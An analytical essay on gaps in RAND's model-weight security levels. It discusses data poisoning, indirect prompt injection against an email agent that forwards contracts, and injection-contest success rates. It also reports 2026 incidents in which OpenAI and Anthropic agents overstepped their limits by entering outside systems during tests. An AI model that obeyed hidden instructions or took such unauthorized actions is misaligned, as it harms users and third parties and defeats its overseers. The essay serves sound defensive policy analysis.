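Poisoning a model may also be easier than stealing it. Most amateurs couldn't steal a terabyte of weights from a guarded data center, but many could write 250 poisoned web pages. If backdoors planted that way survive safety training, RAND's method would put defenses against poisoning near the bottom of the scale, but the Task Force has so far written them only for the top.

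A grade for integrity would also have to cover a longer period than a grade for theft protection. A company that moves its weights into a better guarded building immediately improves their protection against theft, but this doesn't repair a model that learned from poisoned data two years earlier. An integrity grade would therefore have to apply to a particular model and cover its whole history, including who supplied the data and who could change the training code.

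## What weight security leaves open in deployed applications and agents

A company can guard its weights perfectly, train on clean data, and still expose its customers' secrets through the product it sells. Suppose the product is an email agent, a program in which a language model reads a customer's inbox, searches the customer's files and sends replies by itself. A stranger sends the customer an ordinary-looking message that includes instructions for any assistant reading it to find the latest contracts and forward them to another address, and the agent does so. This doesn't set off the developer's alarms for weight theft, because the weights haven't been moved.

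The attack works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's message as one stream of text. A conventional mail program displays a message without treating its words as commands. Developers train models to put the owner's instructions first, but this training only makes a model less likely to obey a stranger.

### Hijacking, stolen access and excessive permissions

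Security specialists call this attack prompt injection. It is direct when the attacker types the hostile text into the model's input, and indirect when the attacker hides the text in something the model will read later, such as an email or a web page. Agent hijacking is a prompt injection that makes an agent act for the attacker.

An attacker who signs in with a stolen password or API key can use whatever its owner is allowed to use, without needing to trick the model. The people who reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access in April 2026 could likewise use it without having its weights.

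Excessive permissions are rights to read or do more than a job requires. They increase what an attacker can gain from an attack. If the email agent can sort messages but not open files or send anything, the stranger's hidden lines might at worst make it put a message in the wrong folder.

### What RAND asks about a public model

RAND considers how to protect a model in five environments, including public API deployment, but the danger it considers there is the loss of the weights. The same hidden lines therefore fall within the framework if they make a model run code that brings a thief closer to the weights, which RAND calls "prompt-triggered code execution," but not if they make an agent forward contracts. RAND also leaves out the misuse of legitimate APIs.

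Some of RAND's measures would help the email customer anyway. At SL2, developers train their models on hostile inputs and put secret text before each user's prompt. At SL3 they also search for hostile inputs, and at SL4 for hostile outputs. A detector for hidden commands is useful whether the attacker wants weights or contracts. Even SL1 includes least privilege, the principle that each user and program should have only the access it needs.

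But the developer controls only part of the email agent. The customer decides which folders to connect and whether the agent may send messages without asking. A security level for the developer's systems can't cover those choices, so two customers of the same SL4 developer could face very different risks.

### How often hijacking works

Researchers have measured hijacking in large public contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 leading models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4 percent. Attackers did much better when they hid their instructions in outside material:

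| Kind of violation | Success when typed to the agent | Success when hidden in outside material |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |

The overall rate includes every failed experiment, so it understates what a practiced attacker can do. When the researchers ran a set of the contest's attacks against the models, they produced 20 to 60 percent of the forbidden behaviors with a single query, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure was close to 100 percent for most models.

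A later contest covered agents that call software tools, write code or operate a computer. Participants had to hijack the agent through outside content and leave no sign of it in the final answer, which is often all that a user reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate of 3.2 percent is close to the 2025 figure, but the newer contest set a harder task, so the similar rates don't show that defenses failed to improve.

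The seventeenfold difference between the best and worst models suggests that a developer's choices matter a great deal. It may still not be enough for an agent that accepts mail from anyone, since an attacker can keep writing. If each attempt succeeds independently at the contest's rates, the chance of at least one success grows as follows:

| Success rate per message | After 10 messages | After 100 messages | After 1,000 messages |
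|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

If the developer adds a filter that catches nine out of ten of the attacks that would otherwise work, the lower rate falls to 0.05 percent. There would still be a 39 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 messages succeeds. Real attempts aren't independent, and a customer might notice hundreds of strange emails, but an attacker can spread them over many customers and needs only one careless configuration.

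These rates would also be hard to place on RAND's feasibility scale, because the score would depend on the number of messages. For a single message, every model in the 2026 contest would score 1, the lowest rating, which calls for no countermeasure. For an operation of 100 messages, which an amateur could afford, the best model would score 2 and the worst 5.

### Agents that reached outside systems

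In the best-known incidents of 2026, agents reached other people's computers during training or tests. The agents were developers' own models, and nobody had hijacked them.

On June 18, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government said the model had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The company notified the responsible agency on September 10, 84 days after the June 18 access (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

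OpenAI's disclosure of the July break-in at Hugging Face led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Two of the three hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or of stolen sensitive information.

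The first search had missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, and then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, 2026).

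In all four of the earlier cases, the model was taking part in a hacking exercise without its usual safeguards. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. A separate incident at Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that the badly configured network was not the whole problem. Testers there had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorized actions. In *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026), Anthropic blamed both its operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

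### Why an agent is a poor fit for a scale of thieves

An agent that a developer runs starts inside the company's systems with valid credentials. It has no budget of its own, was not sent by an adversary, and may not try to obtain the weights.

The threat on RAND's scale most similar to an agent is the insider in OC3, and some measures against insiders also work for agents. A person can approve an agent's sensitive actions just as a colleague approves an engineer's. Other measures don't work as well. A company can test a model before using it, but it can't check the model's debts, past employers or foreign contacts. RAND's feasibility scores also depend on whether an attacker would accept the risk of getting caught, and the threat of prison is unlikely to deter an agent.

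Nevo's calculation about 50 employees assumed that each decides independently whether to leak the weights, which isn't true of 50 copies of one model. If all the copies would behave alike in a certain situation, the chance of a failure might be no higher than with a single copy, but a failure would involve all 50. For the same reason, using one copy to check another is a weak safeguard.

Security against theft can still limit what an agent does. The isolated network on RAND's SL5 list would have kept a model from reaching Australia. But a cap on outgoing data might have made no difference, because an agent can send damaging commands in a few kilobytes. A developer could also apply the strictest rules only to the machines that store its weights and run its test agents elsewhere with an open connection.

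US agencies have begun to treat such events as a separate category. Their guidance uses the term "super intelligence," which a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence." *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another organization's server, but an agent that makes an unauthorized payment may cause a control incident without any hacking.

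The definition excludes actions that result from an attacker's prompt injection or a planted backdoor, since the agencies count those as instructed. The hijacked email agent wouldn't qualify. Anthropic's four cases are harder to classify. The company had told its models to attack targets in a simulation, so in one sense they followed instructions, but the real organizations were not part of the exercise. The distinction matters little to an organization whose server an agent has entered, but more to the developer, which has to decide whether to repair the network, the instructions or the model.

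NIST, NSA and CISA recommend ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies want developers to limit each agent to the access its task requires, allow connections only to approved addresses where possible, and build ways to stop an agent quickly. They also advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security mistakes, and to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights. A model that sent its own weights to an outside server would cause the loss RAND wants to prevent, even if none of the attackers RAND describes were involved.

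### Security guidance for deployed systems

NIST is working on AI overlays for SP 800-53, the catalog of security controls on which the SL5 Task Force built its draft. The Task Force started from the strongest attacker, while NIST starts from what an organization uses AI for. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five use cases: adapting and using a generative assistant, using and fine-tuning a predictive system, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI.

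This approach suits the email agent better than a ranking of who might steal the weights. An overlay for single agents could require a company to separate reading email from sending it, or to log every file the agent opens. But progress has been slow. NIST published its concept paper in August 2025, and in January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive systems, such as those that screen résumés or loan applications. In October 2026, its overlays for agents were still proposals.

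Industry mostly supports this direction. NIST asked for comments on whether existing frameworks need extensions for agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that the most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was to extend those frameworks instead of building a new one. Both companies sell AI services and have a commercial reason to prefer rules they already follow, although extending those rules would also save their customers effort.

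In December 2025 OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of the ten most critical security risks for agents. More than 100 specialists helped develop the list, which OWASP calls a starting point for reducing those risks. A small company can work through ten risks far more easily than a government catalog. But the list doesn't measure protection, so a company that has considered all ten risks may still have handled them badly.

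Britain's NCSC urged organizations to isolate agents from other systems, supervise them and restrict their access (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The advice resembles the American guidance, so specialists seem to agree broadly on the first steps, even though nobody has a scale for measuring the result.

One reason there is no scale is that attacks on AI differ in several ways at once. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft that NIST opened for comment in November, classifies them by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. RAND could reduce its attackers to five classes partly because it held the goal fixed. An attacker who wants a company's contracts and one who wants to embarrass it may need quite different abilities.

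### Whether grades would help

Any grade for deployment would have to account for what each application may read and do. The four invented applications below could all use the same model and have the same chance of being hijacked:

| Application | May read | May do without approval | Likely result of a successful hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summarizer | Public web pages | Write a summary | A misleading summary |
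| Mail sorter | One inbox | Move messages between folders | Important messages go unseen |
| Email agent | One inbox and company files | Send messages | Contracts reach a stranger |
| Payment agent | Invoices | Pay suppliers up to a set limit | The company loses money |

A grade for the model alone would be the same for all four. It would still have some value, because a buyer has good reason to prefer a model with a hijack rate of 0.5 percent over one with a rate of 8.5 percent. But permissions can matter more. In this example, switching to the model with the lower rate reduces the expected loss by a factor of 17, while lowering the payment agent's limit from $50,000 to $500 reduces the most that one payment can cost by a factor of 100, whichever model the company uses.

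A better scale might therefore grade the damage an application could do if an attacker fully controlled it. The lowest grade could cover applications that can only produce text for a person to read, and the highest could cover those that can move large sums of money or operate machinery. An auditor could check much of this from the application's settings, without estimating how likely a hijack is. The method resembles RAND's separate testing of each security layer.

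Such a grade would expire as soon as the customer connected another account, which might take a minute, whereas a data center's walls stay in place for years. It would also be hard to assign when agents work together. An agent that reads strangers' emails but can't open files looks fairly safe, and so does one that can open and send files but takes requests only from inside the company. But if the first can pass requests to the second, a stranger's email may cause the second to open and send files. The grade would have to cover the whole arrangement of agents, and large companies may run thousands of such arrangements.

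Grading may be more practical for incidents. The US agencies ask organizations to set criteria for scoring the severity of control incidents, and they list severity scores as an area for further work. A common score would let officials compare the Medicare breach with an agent that opened one wrong file, and it would be based on something that had happened. But it would come too late to protect the first victim, and it would depend on developers finding and reporting their own incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

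### Whether RAND should answer for this gap

RAND's defenders can fairly reply that a framework for securing model weights shouldn't be faulted for not covering other assets, and RAND stated what it left out. A framework that also covered every email agent and payment tool would be much longer, and its levels would probably mean less. It would also need criteria for customers' settings, whereas RAND wrote for the companies that develop models.

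The reply works for RAND but not for a developer that cites its security level to reassure buyers. A bank considering the email agent would learn from an SL4 grade that most routine state operations would probably fail to steal the model, but almost nothing about whether a stranger's message could make the agent empty a shared folder.

The bank does benefit indirectly from weight security. An attacker with a stolen copy of the model could try thousands of hidden messages against it in private, with no developer watching and no account to lose, and then send the bank only the one that worked. Strong weight security prevents this, but the attacker might still be able to practice on a model that anyone can download, since the attacks in the 2025 contest also worked on models that hadn't taken part.
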